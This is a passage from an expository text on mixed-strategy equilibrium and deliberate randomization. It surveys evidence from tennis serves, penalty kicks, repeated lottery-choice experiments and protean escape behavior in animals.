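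In a real match nobody knows these percentages. A videotape shows where each serve went and who won the point, but not which side the returner expected. If the returner mixes as equilibrium requires, the server must win equally often with both serves, whatever the payoffs are. Comparing the two win rates therefore tests the returner's mixing, even though the data are about serves. A second prediction is that the direction of each serve should be independent of the ones before it, because in the simplest model earlier serves have no effect on later points.

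Walker and Wooders coded ten long tennis matches played between 1974 and 1997, most of them finals of major tournaments. The chance of winning a point depends on who is serving and from which side of the court, so they treated each match as four separate games, for a total of 40 games and 3,026 first serves. Servers won 64 percent of points after serving left and 65 percent after serving right. Walker and Wooders then tested whether the two win rates were equal in each game. They rejected equality at the 5 percent level in one game, while chance alone should produce about two rejections in 40 tests. In that game, Pete Sampras, serving to Andre Agassi from the right-hand side in 1995, won 61 percent of points with serves to the left and 85 percent with serves to the right. In a laboratory card game, the same test rejected equal win rates for 10 of 50 players, when chance would produce two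 or three.

The servers did worse on the second prediction, since they switched sides too often, as novices do in the laboratory.

With so few serves, the test could easily have missed a real difference. If every returner in the illustrative game had expected left only half the time, servers would have won 68.5 percent of points on one side and 61 percent on the other. The test would still have missed that gap 42 percent of the time. Walker and Wooders also chose long matches, and matches may run long partly because both players mix well.

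### Penalty kicks and changing opponents

The penalty kick in soccer is a similar game, in which the kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players succeeded at statistically the same rate whichever side they picked, and that their choices were serially independent. ("Minimax" play is the same as equilibrium play when one side's gain is the other's loss.) His data covered 1,417 kicks, and he could reject equal scoring rates at the 5 percent level for only 2 of 22 kickers.

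Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, object that this analysis ignores differences between opponents. Suppose a kicker takes 100 penalties against a strong goalkeeper and 100 against a weak one. He scores 60 percent of the time against the strong goalkeeper and 90 percent against the weak one, whichever side he picks. If he kicks left 70 times against the strong goalkeeper and 30 times against the weak one, pooling the two opponents makes his scoring rate 69 percent on the left and 81 percent on the right, even though neither side is better against either goalkeeper.

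*Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* finds this problem in real penalty kicks between pairs of players who faced each other repeatedly. Most players' behavior fits equilibrium when opponents are analyzed separately, but differences in scoring rates appear when opponents are treated as identical. Pooling opponents can also hide real differences, so Palacios-Huerta's result is weaker evidence than the number of kicks suggests.

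### Half a million serves

In tennis, the same two people play each other for hours. Gauriot and colleagues used records from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, for 3,172 professional matches between 2005 and 2009. After they removed games with errors in the score, 465,262 serves remained.

A sample this large exposed a flaw in the earlier test. For each game, Walker and Wooders had calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference in win rates at least as large as the one observed if the true win rates were equal. They checked whether the 40 p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be in equilibrium. But their formula for the p-values is only approximate when a game has few serves, and the error, though too small to matter across 40 games, distorts the test across thousands. Gauriot and colleagues ran simulations of 7,000 games of 30 serves each in which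 every returner mixed perfectly, and the old test rejected equilibrium every time.

Their replacement test uses exact probabilities, with a random draw to fill the gaps between possible counts. The draw makes the result vary slightly from run to run, so they ran the test 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates in one run for men's first serves and in 45 percent of runs for women's first serves. The new test also confirmed Walker and Wooders' original finding.

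The result for men is informative because the test is sensitive. In the illustrative game, if every returner expected left 65 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent, the test would detect the error 85 percent of the time. If some returners erred in the opposite direction, the errors would partly cancel and be harder to detect.

Among women, win rates were equal against returners ranked in the top half of the sample, but not against those in the bottom half. A second test in the paper's appendix, which involves no random draw, doesn't find a departure from equal win rates against lower-ranked women, but that test is much less sensitive. The departure in the first test is small, and Gauriot and colleagues estimate that it is about what would result if returners in the illustrative game expected left 65.3 percent of the time. A server who took full advantage would win 65.3 percent of points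 instead of 65, and 51.4 percent of three-set matches instead of 50.

Both sexes switched sides too often. The estimates imply that after serving right, a man who uses each side equally overall serves right again 42 percent of the time, and a woman 34 percent. Higher-ranked men showed less of this bias, but ranking made no difference among women. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men's faster serves put more pressure on them to mix well. A man who returns predictably may lose too often to reach the big tournaments, while a woman can more easily make up for it later in the rally.

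### A model with memory

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) conclude that even the best players are not in equilibrium. They focused on ten pairings of server and returner among six men who had all been ranked first in the world, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They counted serves aimed at the returner's body as a third direction.

Anderson and colleagues model a whole service game, in which one player keeps serving until someone has at least four points and leads by at least two. The server's situation consists of the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of his last two first serves. They call the influence of those earlier serves muscle memory. Repeating a serve may make the server more accurate, or the returner may be better prepared for it.

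For each pairing, they estimated how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. The server's chance of winning the service game from situation s with a serve in direction d is then

W(s, d) = P(in) · [P(win) · W(point won) + (1 − P(win)) · W(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) · W(miss),

where each W on the right is his chance from the situation that follows. A missed first serve leads to a second serve, and a missed second serve loses the point. Solving these equations together gives the best direction in every situation. If the server uses all three directions in equilibrium, they must all give him the same chance in each of the model's 298 situations.

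Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings. When they left muscle memory out of the model, they rejected it for only two.

The calculated best serves would raise the chance of winning a service game by about 10 percentage points on average. Federer serving to Djokovic would gain the least, going from 81.8 to 87.7 percent, and Nadal serving to Djokovic would gain the most, going from 71.2 to 91.6 percent. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who goes from winning 50 percent of points to 55 percent goes from winning 50 percent of service games to 62 percent. Even so, if Nadal's chances were the same on every point, he would have to win about 71 percent of points instead of 59 to gain that much. It would be surprising if he had missed so large an advantage.

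The true gains are probably smaller, because picking the best of several noisy estimates tends to favor serves that were lucky in the data. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by testing their strategy against randomly altered estimates, but they centered the alterations on the estimates that had produced the strategy. Testing it on matches left out of the estimation would be a stronger check. The calculation also assumes that returners don't change their behavior. Anderson and colleagues advise players against adopting these serves because returners would eventually adapt.

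The evidence for muscle memory is also uneven. Earlier serves clearly influenced where nine of the ten servers aimed next, but they had a statistically detectable effect on the outcomes for only two pairings, and barely for those. Anderson and colleagues think returners may adjust their position and cancel the effect. That is possible, but the nine rejections would then rely on differences in outcomes that are hard to detect directly. A more cautious version of the test, restricted to six scores, rejected equal chances of winning the point for three pairings.

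### How far the studies conflict

Gauriot and colleagues test whether serves to the left and right win equally often on average within a match, while Anderson and colleagues test whether they do so at every score and after every recent sequence of serves. Both groups' findings could be true of the same player. Suppose a man wins 70 percent of points when he repeats his last direction and 60 percent when he switches. If he chooses sides by tossing a coin, he wins 65 percent of points in each direction, so he passes the first test. He fails the second because he could win 70 percent by repeating his last direction until the returner noticed.

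The two studies roughly agree on the averages for elite men but disagree about serial dependence. Gauriot and colleagues count it as a mistake that a returner could exploit. Anderson and colleagues show that it can be part of an equilibrium if earlier serves affect later ones, so excessive switching doesn't by itself prove that the server is randomizing badly.

Averages can also hide the effect of the score. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best male servers and separates ordinary points from pressure points, such as those that could cost the server the game. The pooled data mostly pass the equal-win-rate test, but separating the points leads to a clear rejection of equilibrium, because most of the servers used their better serves more often under pressure. John Isner, for example, served wide from the left-hand side more often on those points. This may be good strategy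 if returners get used to a serve they see too often. But the study pools each server's matches against different opponents, and stronger returners create more pressure points, so differences between opponents may explain part of the change.

### What serves reveal about the server

In the Hawk-Eye data, men hitting second serves from the right-hand side of the court aimed right 70 percent of the time. They won 52.0 percent of those points, compared with 52.5 percent when they aimed left. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that they value a serve to the right 0.85/β more than one to the left, the same mistake he made about Column in the matching-pennies game. The two serves were about equally good, so the frequencies aren't evidence that the players prefer either side.

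If one serve wins more often than another in the same situation, a server who only wants to win should stop using the worse one, at least until the returner adapts. If the server keeps using both, some of the variation is error, though not necessarily the kind in the Boltzmann model. Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which servers make random errors and may also misjudge how well each serve works. They estimated that the random errors were small and that mistaken beliefs caused most of the shortfall from optimal play. An observer who attributed the whole shortfall to a low β would wrongly conclude that these players choose carelessly.

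These tests also assume that the server cares only about winning the point. Suppose that in the illustrative game, serving right hurts the shoulder of the tennis player from the first section, and she would give up 2 percentage points of her chance of winning the point to avoid it. In the new equilibrium, the returner expects left 71 percent of the time instead of 67, and she wins 64.1 percent of points when she serves left and 66.1 percent when she serves right. Her dislike of serving right affects her win rates but not how often she serves right. She still serves left 8 times in 15, because the returner's payoffs haven't changed.

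An analyst who assumes that the player cares only about winning the point will treat the 2-point gap as error, while one who assumes that she is playing well will treat it as the value she places on sparing her shoulder. Tennis researchers can reasonably make the first assumption, but someone trying to find out what she wants can't, because it already specifies what she wants.

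## Repeated-choice experiments: do people randomize without an opponent?

Researchers can check a tennis server's mixing against her win rates, but someone who chooses alone between two gambles has no opponent to fool and no win rate to check. If she takes one gamble today and the other tomorrow, she may, most obviously, have slipped or changed her mind, but she may also be hedging, like Raiffa's chooser with her coin. Economists disagree about how often people vary their choices to hedge.

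### The same question three times in a row

Much of the disagreement concerns an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva. In 2013, 80 students at UCLA chose between pairs of lotteries, each of which paid one of four equally likely amounts in tokens worth 5 cents. In one pair, a risky lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and a steadier one paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The risky lottery pays more on average (50 tokens against 44.5), but half the time it pays only 10. This was one of four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva called hard. In three easy questions, one lottery was clearly better, although the other could occasionally pay a little more. In another three, one lottery paid at least as much whatever happened, as in a choice between a sure 103 tokens and a sure 98.

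Each pair appeared three times in this form, scattered among the others, and nobody told the students about the repeats. In a fourth appearance, students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin to choose between the two lotteries. Later in the session, seven of the pairs appeared three times in a row, and students were told in the instructions that these pairs would repeat.

Students were paid for only one of these rounds, drawn at random. If every round had paid, a student could have taken each lottery once and collected from both. If the draw falls on a question where she picked the risky lottery twice and the steady one once, she has a two-thirds chance of playing the risky lottery. She then averages 48.2 tokens, less than the 50 she would get by picking the risky lottery every time, though she might still prefer the mixture.

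Ninety percent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent did when the repeats came in a row. Fewer, 29 percent, bought the coin at least once. Nearly all the variation came from the hard questions. Between 33 and 48 percent of students varied their consecutive answers on each hard question, and nobody did so when choosing between 98 and 103.

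The share of people who vary their answers at least once grows quickly with the number of questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that in the scattered part, students gave the same answer all three times in more than 78 percent of cases. Modest inconsistency is also enough to produce a mixed set of three answers. Someone who picks her favorite 82 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give a mixed set 44 percent of the time.

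At the end of the experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the students why they had varied their consecutive answers. Two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study sorted the replies. They agreed on how to classify 52 of the students who had varied, and 41 of those said they had done it on purpose. Six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. Around 70 percent of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversifying or the different risks of the two lotteries.

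One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But when only one round counts, varying can't raise the average payment above that of the better lottery. Some students may therefore have varied on purpose and been wrong about what it would do for them, so an observer can't assume that deliberate variation served their interests.

Three short follow-ups each used one question, repeated three times with a warning. Half of 26 Caltech students varied their answers to the risky-or-steady question when each token was worth ten times as much. At the University of California, Irvine, 47 students chose between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, and 34 percent varied their answers. Another 57 chose between two options for themselves and two strangers. One gave all three people $13 each, and the other gave the student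 $17, one stranger $27 and the other stranger $1. In this group, 42 percent varied their answers. The Irvine students knew less was at stake, because the experimenters paid only 6 of the first group and 12 of the second for this task.

### What the warning and the repetition rule out

Agranov and Ortoleva used the consecutive repeats to distinguish the three explanations of variable choice. If a student's tastes change with mood or circumstance, they should stay the same for the few seconds between repeats. If she makes errors because she has gathered too little evidence about the lotteries, she has no reason to gather more for a question she has just answered. In both cases she should repeat her choice, so only a student who wants to randomize should vary it.

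Both predictions depend on assumptions that aren't in the original models, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. A random utility model with a new shock at every click can explain the 71 percent, and so can a drift diffusion model in which the student consults her memory afresh each time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this version a standard reading of the drift diffusion model, because the noise in it comes from the brain's computation of value and persists even when the question is familiar.

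On hard questions in the consecutive part, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two. Two seconds is about how long it took to move the mouse and click, and students were not significantly slower on these repeats than on repeats of the 98-or-103 question. These times fit a student who settles on a plan and then carries it out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people also speed up as they get used to a screen. In addition, the software recorded times in whole seconds, so it could have missed a brief second look at the lotteries.

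Even so, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the consecutive repeats as convincing evidence that people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious. They still worry that the warning may have suggested to students that they were supposed to vary their choices. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested this in a related experiment by adding instructions that strongly hinted the researchers wanted people *not* to vary, and the share who varied stayed the same.

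The two sides therefore disagree mainly about scattered repeats, which resemble the data economists usually use to estimate preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva rely on a correlation to argue that students were randomizing there too. A student who varied her consecutive answers to a hard question was 14 percentage points more likely to have varied her scattered answers to the same question. This correlation is weak, and it would also appear if she simply found the two lotteries nearly equal.

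### Hard questions or close ones?

Agranov and Ortoleva argued that strength of preference, meaning how close two options are in value, couldn't explain their results. Once they controlled for whether a question was hard, the estimated difference in value between the lotteries had little reliable effect.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. The lotteries' average payments differ by 0 to 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by 15 to 59.75 in the easy ones. The labels therefore sort the questions almost perfectly by how close the lotteries are in value, so a regression that includes both the label and the difference in value can't properly separate their effects. The overlap arose because Agranov and Ortoleva labeled a question hard if people in a pilot split evenly and took a long time, which is how people behave when two options are close.

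To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran the first of three new experiments that they describe as preregistered. They gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, including seven from the UCLA study and 30 new ones, most of which were of intermediate closeness. Each pair appeared four times, scattered through the experiment. Another 20 pairs appeared once, which the researchers used to estimate each student's attitude to risk. They could then calculate how far apart the lotteries in the 37 repeated pairs were for that student without using the choices they wanted to explain.

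Students varied their answers on about half of the hard pairs, 1.5 percent of the easy ones and 16 percent of the new ones. Across the 37 pairs, average consistency rose with the average difference in estimated utility (correlation 0.71), as the strength-of-preference account predicts.

Individual cases are much less predictable. The estimated difference explains only about 5 percent of the variation in consistency across all combinations of student and pair. On the seven UCLA pairs it explains 8 percent, and adding labels for hard and dominated pairs raises that to 25 percent. If the hard label were just a cruder version of the same measure, it would probably add less, though it might still add this much if the utility estimates are imprecise or if consistency levels off once the lotteries are far enough apart, both of which are plausible.

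Questions with an obvious answer are a clearer problem for the account. The sure 103 and the sure 98 differ by 5 tokens, and the risky and steady lotteries differ by 5.5 tokens on average, yet nobody at UCLA varied on the first pair and 45 percent varied on the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same pattern in Zurich, where only 4 of 103 students varied on the first pair, and they concede that the usual random utility models can't explain it. They prefer a version in which a person's attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next. No attitude to risk makes a sure 98 better than a sure 103, so this version predicts perfect consistency on the first pair, as does the hedging model.

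### Do people's answers match the mixture they ask for?

If students vary their answers because they want a mixture, they should choose that mixture when offered it. The Zurich experiment tested this directly. After the repeated choices, students saw each pair of lotteries again and were offered five urns, each holding four balls. A ball drawn at random from an urn would decide which lottery the student played. One urn, for example, held three balls for the risky lottery and one for the steady one. The five urns covered every proportion that four answers can produce, from all of one lottery to all of the other.

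Students picked a mixed urn in 945 cases (about a quarter of the time). Their four earlier answers matched the urn's proportions in only 144 of those cases (15.2 percent). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people's inconsistent answers produce the mixtures they want.

Even people who randomize will often fail to match their desired mixture exactly. Someone who wants a half-and-half mixture and mentally tosses a fair coin each time will split four answers evenly only 37.5 percent of the time. If the students had drawn each answer at random with the probabilities they later asked for, about 41 percent of cases would have matched. The rejection holds against this fairer benchmark, because the actual share of matches was far below 41 percent, and students gave the same answer all four times in 61 percent of the 945 cases, compared with about 25 percent expected from random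 drawing.

Students varied their four answers in 716 cases, and in 51 percent of these they later picked a mixed urn. When their answers were consistent, they picked one 19 percent of the time. So in about half the inconsistent cases, the student turned down a free mixture, which error or a change of taste explains better than hedging does. In the other half, she may have been mixing on purpose, or she may have found the lotteries so close that she wavered and didn't mind a random draw.

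Alós-Ferrer and colleagues favor the second possibility, because students also asked for mixtures more often when the lotteries were close. Closeness can explain when people accept a mixture but not why they would want one, since an expected-utility maximizer never gains by mixing. The researchers suggest that people who have struggled with a choice may be glad to leave it to chance. They would still be randomizing deliberately, but to escape the decision rather than because they liked the mixture.

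### Paying for a coin toss

Indifference is a poor explanation for why someone would pay a token for a coin toss between two lotteries, since an indifferent person could pick either one for free. A random-utility chooser wouldn't pay for the toss either, because at the moment of choice she has a definite favorite or is indifferent.

In their third experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recruited 221 people online and offered to let a coin toss choose for them in the seven UCLA pairs. For each pair, they offered the toss for free and at 10, 30 and 50 pence. People took the toss 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it cost money, and 165 of the 221 never paid for one.

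This result is closer to the 29 percent at UCLA than it sounds, because the two figures count different things. If 165 people never paid for a coin, the other 56, or 25 percent of the sample, paid at least once. They had 21 chances to do so, compared with 10 at UCLA, and their cheapest coin cost more than the 5 cents UCLA students paid. In both studies, about a quarter of people occasionally paid to randomize, and nearly everyone declined nearly every time.

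Some of the online purchases look careless. People bought the coin on 7.0 percent of hard questions, 5.5 percent of easy ones, and 5.2 percent of those where one lottery was plainly better. A coin toss between 98 and 103, for example, can't be a hedge. Buying the coin also wasn't reliably related to the estimated difference in utility, and was hardly related to giving inconsistent answers. At UCLA, 24 percent of students bought a coin on at least one hard question, but only 4 percent did on a question where one lottery was plainly better, so more of the students' purchases were probably deliberate.

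The second experiment had shown a small effect of closeness on explicit randomization. In it, 225 people saw every pair twice, once with a "tax" that halved all the payments and so brought the lotteries closer in value. They chose a free coin flip 4.7 percent of the time without the tax and 5.5 percent with it. People also lose less by choosing carelessly when the payments are halved, so the increase may reflect less effort as well as closer values.

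How often people accept a random draw also depends on how the experimenter presents it. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews an experiment in which 53 percent of participants let a coin flip decide when the flip was free. In another experiment, the option that led to the same kind of draw was labeled "I am not sure what to choose," and people chose it less than 10 percent of the time.

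The online participants also explained their choices differently from those at UCLA. Most noticed the scattered repeats, and 84 percent of those who did said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who hadn't, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 described hedging. The UCLA participants had been asked about consecutive repeats that the experimenters had announced. Deliberate variation seems to be common when people know they will answer the same question several times, and less common when the question comes up again unexpectedly.

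### Conflicting attractions

Factors other than closeness may also make a question hard. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the UCLA design with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. When the repeats were scattered, 38 percent of choices on hard questions and 34 percent on easy ones differed from the student's first answer to the same question. When the repeats were consecutive, the figures were 27 and 20 percent. Answers also varied with the new lotteries, whether deliberately or not, but the gap between hard and easy questions largely disappeared.

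The researchers think that students vary their choices when the lotteries' noticeable features favor different options. In one pair, the first lottery offered a 75 percent chance of 10 and a 25 percent chance of 30, and the second offered a 50 percent chance of 30, a 12.5 percent chance of 10 and a 37.5 percent chance of nothing. The second will appeal to anyone drawn to the top prize, but it can pay nothing, so anyone who dreads that will like the first. On this view, a student who usually plays safe will occasionally try for the 30.

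The evidence for the strength-of-preference account is mixed. Manghi and colleagues report that differences in average payment don't predict switching, and one analysis supports this. But in two later analyses, students switched significantly less when the averages were further apart, as the account predicts.

A second problem is that random error could also produce their finding that students were more likely to be departing from their first answer when they chose the lottery with the better chance of 30. Suppose everybody picks the safe lottery 80 percent of the time, purely by chance. A choice of the risky lottery will then differ from the first answer 80 percent of the time, and a choice of the safe one 20 percent of the time. The finding that students switch more when attractions conflict is less affected by this problem, but it doesn't show that they switch on purpose, because conflicting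 attractions could make a student's tastes waver just as easily as they could give her something to hedge.

### What the hand does

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by recording how people moved the mouse. They put the UCLA questions to 49 students at the University of Southern California. Students began each choice by clicking at the bottom of the screen, and the lotteries then appeared in the top corners. A student who knows what she wants moves the mouse in a nearly straight line, while one who is torn drifts toward one lottery before settling on the other. They measured the area between the actual path and a straight line.

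With scattered repeats, the area stayed the same across answers, so students seem to have weighed the lotteries afresh each time. With consecutive repeats, the area was large for the first answer and dropped sharply afterward. This drop supports the view that students do most of their thinking at the start, using a finer measure than whole seconds.

The researchers also compared answers that departed from a student's first choice with answers that repeated it. They reasoned that noise should make the paths of departing answers more crooked, whereas a student who was randomizing deliberately should move just as smoothly either way. On scattered repeats, 37 of the 49 students moved equally smoothly in both cases, which Adamo and Coricelli count as evidence of deliberate randomization. The other 12 had varied their answers even on questions where one lottery was plainly better. They moved more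 erratically when departing from their first choice, which suggests error.

On consecutive repeats, however, the same 37 students' paths were more crooked when they departed from their first choice. By the test just described, that points to noise, even though the case for deliberate randomization is otherwise strongest here. Adamo and Coricelli attribute the crookedness to planning. It could also be muscular, since a hand that has just gone left may start left again before it turns. The shape of a path therefore doesn't identify the reason for a choice without further assumptions.

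The study also found no reliable link between changing answers when the hard questions were repeated at scattered points and changing them when the questions were repeated in a row. The estimate was 5 percentage points, but it was uncertain enough to be compatible with both zero and the 14 points found at UCLA. For the Rome students, the link was about 14 points on their hard questions. If the two kinds of variation have a common source, it accounts for a small part of each.

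### Offering people their own mixture

A person who creates a mixture because she likes it best should choose it again when it is offered alongside one of the options it combines. Adeney (2026) tested this in *Motivating Mixtures*. In the main version of the experiment, participants used a slider to blend two lotteries in steps of 10 percent. Later they saw their own blend beside one of the original lotteries and could blend those two.

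Suppose someone chooses a blend of 70 percent lottery A and 30 percent lottery B, and is then asked to divide the weight between that blend and A. If she prefers the blend to everything else available, she should put all the weight on it. If the 70 percent only reflects a noisy preference for A over B, she should also prefer A to the blend and give A more than half the weight. Adeney tested a third possibility, that people blend because they have no settled preference, by letting them skip a question and receive an unknown blend. They skipped fewer than 9 percent of the first set of questions and usually answered the follow-up to a question they had skipped, so the results gave this explanation little support.

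About half of the answers were true blends. On the follow-up questions, 14.8 percent of responses fit a preference for the blend, counting any response that gave the blend at least 90 percent of the weight. Random slider positions would fit 18.2 percent of the time. The noisy-preference account fit 75.7 percent of responses, and Adeney concludes that noise is the main reason people mix.

That conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because the noisy-preference account covers so many slider positions that random responses would fit it 60 percent of the time, or 68.5 percent after allowing for how often people chose each blend. Judging by these chance figures, the calculation counts everyone who first chose an equal blend of the lotteries as fitting the account, whatever they did next. Those people make up about 40 percent of those counted as fitting. Among everyone else, about 65 percent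 responded as the account predicts, compared with 55 percent expected by chance. The evidence against a preference for the blend is stronger than the evidence for noise.

Some participants may also not have recognized their own blends, because the screen showed a blend as a single lottery with its own list of prizes. In a second version, Adeney told people that their earlier choices would reappear, and the share of responses that fit a preference for the blend rose to 23.7 percent, which is above chance. In a third version, participants chose between the two lotteries ten times, and how often they chose each one determined the blend. The share fell to 11.4 percent. People whose repeated choices add up to a mixture usually don't want that mixture for its own sake.

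### Wide ranges, steady habits and university rankings

Other experiments measure the range of choices over which people want to randomize. In one that Agranov and Ortoleva describe in their 2022 overview, people chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could assign a probability to each. On average they wanted to randomize for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. Exact indifference can't explain this, because $5.30 and $12 can't both be worth exactly as much as the gamble. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that people may instead be unsure at exactly what amount their preference switches. In that case an observer could still learn that the person knows how much the gamble is worth to them only to within several dollars.

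Randomizing also seems to be a habit that people carry from one task to another. Agranov and colleagues had 84 students at Ohio State University face the same choice twenty times on one screen, with one of the twenty counting for money, in each of four kinds of task, two of them games. Fifty-two percent of the students varied their choices in all four tasks, and 17 percent in none. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this consistency would also appear if some people are noisier than others. But noise seems less likely when the twenty choices appear together, and most students said afterward that they had varied them consciously.

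Students who randomized consciously weren't always hedging. One task offered a bet with a 75 percent chance of $25 and a 25 percent chance of $5, or the same bet with the chances reversed. A student who takes the better bet 15 times out of 20 lowers her chance of the $25 from 75 to 62.5 percent and gives up $2.50 on average. Close to 70 percent of students mixed their answers in at least one task of this kind. The better bet was less obvious here because the worse one still won on some draws. At UCLA, students could see at a glance that one lottery paid more whichever way the die fell.

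When students made the twenty choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed between the better and worse bets fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40 percent. It stayed there when they returned to the original format. The same change made no difference to mixing between a risky bet and a sure $15. Some people apparently mix because they forget that only one choice counts, and they stop once they notice, but they keep mixing when neither option is plainly better.

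The best-known example outside the laboratory comes from German university admissions. Applicants to a central clearinghouse had to submit several rankings of universities, only one of which would count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14 percent of applicants ranked the universities inconsistently, even where they had nothing to gain strategically. Agranov and Ortoleva cite this as deliberate randomization in an important decision. Because applicants filled in the rankings at the same time, the case is closer to experiments that warn subjects a question will repeat than to those that scatter the repeats. But nobody asked applicants to choose a mixture or pay for one, so some may have made clerical errors or seen a strategic advantage that didn't exist.

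### What an observer can learn from each test

The student who picks the risky lottery two times out of three may be wavering, in which case the Boltzmann estimate of how much more she values the risky lottery may be roughly right. But the estimate has no basis if she wants a two-to-one mixture.

The easiest check is to warn her that the question will be repeated, then ask it three times in a row. If her answers stop varying, the earlier variation probably came from something that changes over minutes or hours, like mood or attention, and the observer can still treat the proportion as a rough sign of how strong her preference is. If they keep varying, he should suspect that she is treating the three answers as a set. He can't be sure that she did so earlier, because the warning may have given her the idea.

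An experimenter can put a lower limit on what randomizing is worth to a subject by offering, for a price, to flip a coin between two lotteries for her. If she considers the offer carefully and pays 5 cents, then either the mixture or not having to decide is worth at least 5 cents more to her than taking the lottery she prefers. He learns much less if she declines, especially when she knows that the question will come up again and she can mix for free by varying her answers. He should also offer the coin on a pair with an obvious winner, to check whether she is considering the offers carefully.

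If he lets her specify a mixture, he can compare it with her actual answers. A large mismatch, such as four identical answers from someone who asks for an even split, counts against the idea that she is following a plan. He can learn little from a small mismatch over four answers. Over forty answers, a student who drew at random with a 75 percent target would usually come within 13 percentage points of it, but few people would answer the same question forty times carefully. He can also give the mixture back to her, as Adeney did, and see whether she keeps it.

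An observer can learn from response times and mouse paths when a person did her thinking. He would see slow, wavering first answers and quick answers when the question is repeated if she had planned to vary her choices, but also if she had made up her mind and then slipped. To tell these apart he would have to ask her, and people sometimes invent reasons for their choices afterward.

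## Animal studies: unpredictability that serves a purpose

A hare can't explain why it zigzags, so animal studies avoid the problem of explanations invented afterward. Researchers can also intervene in ways they can't with people, such as silencing part of a rat's brain during a game. They have used such interventions to test whether an animal that wants a reward, and can learn how to get it, will sometimes ignore what it has learned when choosing.

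### Escaping at random

Biologists call behavior protean if it is adaptive because predators or rivals can't predict it. D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver developed the idea around 1970. The name comes from Proteus, a Greek god who changed shape to elude his pursuers. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, trace the research back to the laboratory, where some caged rats ran and leaped wildly when somebody jangled keys. Researchers took this for a kind of seizure. In 1957 a researcher named Chance noticed that rats with a small box in the cage hid in it instead, so the wild running was apparently an attempt to escape.

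Driver and Humphries described similar behavior in many species. A hare chased by a fox veers left, veers right or runs straight, in no predictable order. Prey may simply run away while the predator is still distant, which suggests the erratic movement is a response to close danger and not just clumsiness.

In *Protean Primates*, Miller extends the idea to social life. If primates gain by predicting each other, natural selection should also favor those that are hard to predict. Miller proposes six possible types of protean social behavior and a model in which mate choice turned this unpredictability into human creativity. These proposals are much more speculative than the descriptions of fleeing hares. Miller writes that primatologists and psychologists have overlooked protean social behavior, so there was little direct evidence.

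Even with fleeing animals, it is easier to see that their paths vary than to show that the variation helps them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017) studied desert rodents and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*. But an animal that turns unpredictably may also be quicker or more alert, so a controlled test has to vary only the unpredictability.

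In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) used artificial prey that a robot moved with magnets from under a fish tank. The predators were blue acara cichlids, which hunt guppies in the wild. When a fish came within 27 centimeters, the prey fled in a straight line. For some fish, the prey fled at the same angle in all 20 trials, and for others the angle was random each time.

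On average, fish took about the same time to catch their prey whether or not they could predict the angle at which it would flee. Fish that could predict the angle approached faster when the prey was going to flee directly away from them, which made up for the longer chase. Fish that couldn't predict it approached at an intermediate speed and accelerated harder if the prey then fled at a sharp angle toward them.

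The extra acceleration may make the predator use more energy, so unpredictability could still help prey in a long chase or lead the predator to hunt something else. The analysis also left out chases of more than ten seconds, on the grounds that the fish probably weren't motivated, so it could have missed a benefit that appeared only in long chases. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou add that random escape might work better against ambush predators, which can't easily correct a strike once begun. They also cite experiments in which people hunting moving targets on a screen were less accurate when the targets turned abruptly and unpredictably.

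If unpredictability doesn't help, something else must explain why real prey vary their escape angles so much. They may be unable to turn or sense the predator precisely enough to repeat an angle, or several directions may be equally good. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* supports a version of the second explanation. In its model, the best escape from a predator that attacks in a straight line can be either sideways or directly away, so prey can use both directions and stay unpredictable with little added risk. Many escapes may also depend more simply on reaction time, which a study described in the University of Amsterdam's *Bigger, faster, but still outfoxed* (2026) found to be the key to why most attacks fail.

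### Rats against a computer

Experimenters can reward animals for being unpredictable. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2014), Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer searched their earlier choices for patterns. A rat got a reward only if it picked the port the computer had not predicted. Choosing at random would therefore earn a reward half the time.

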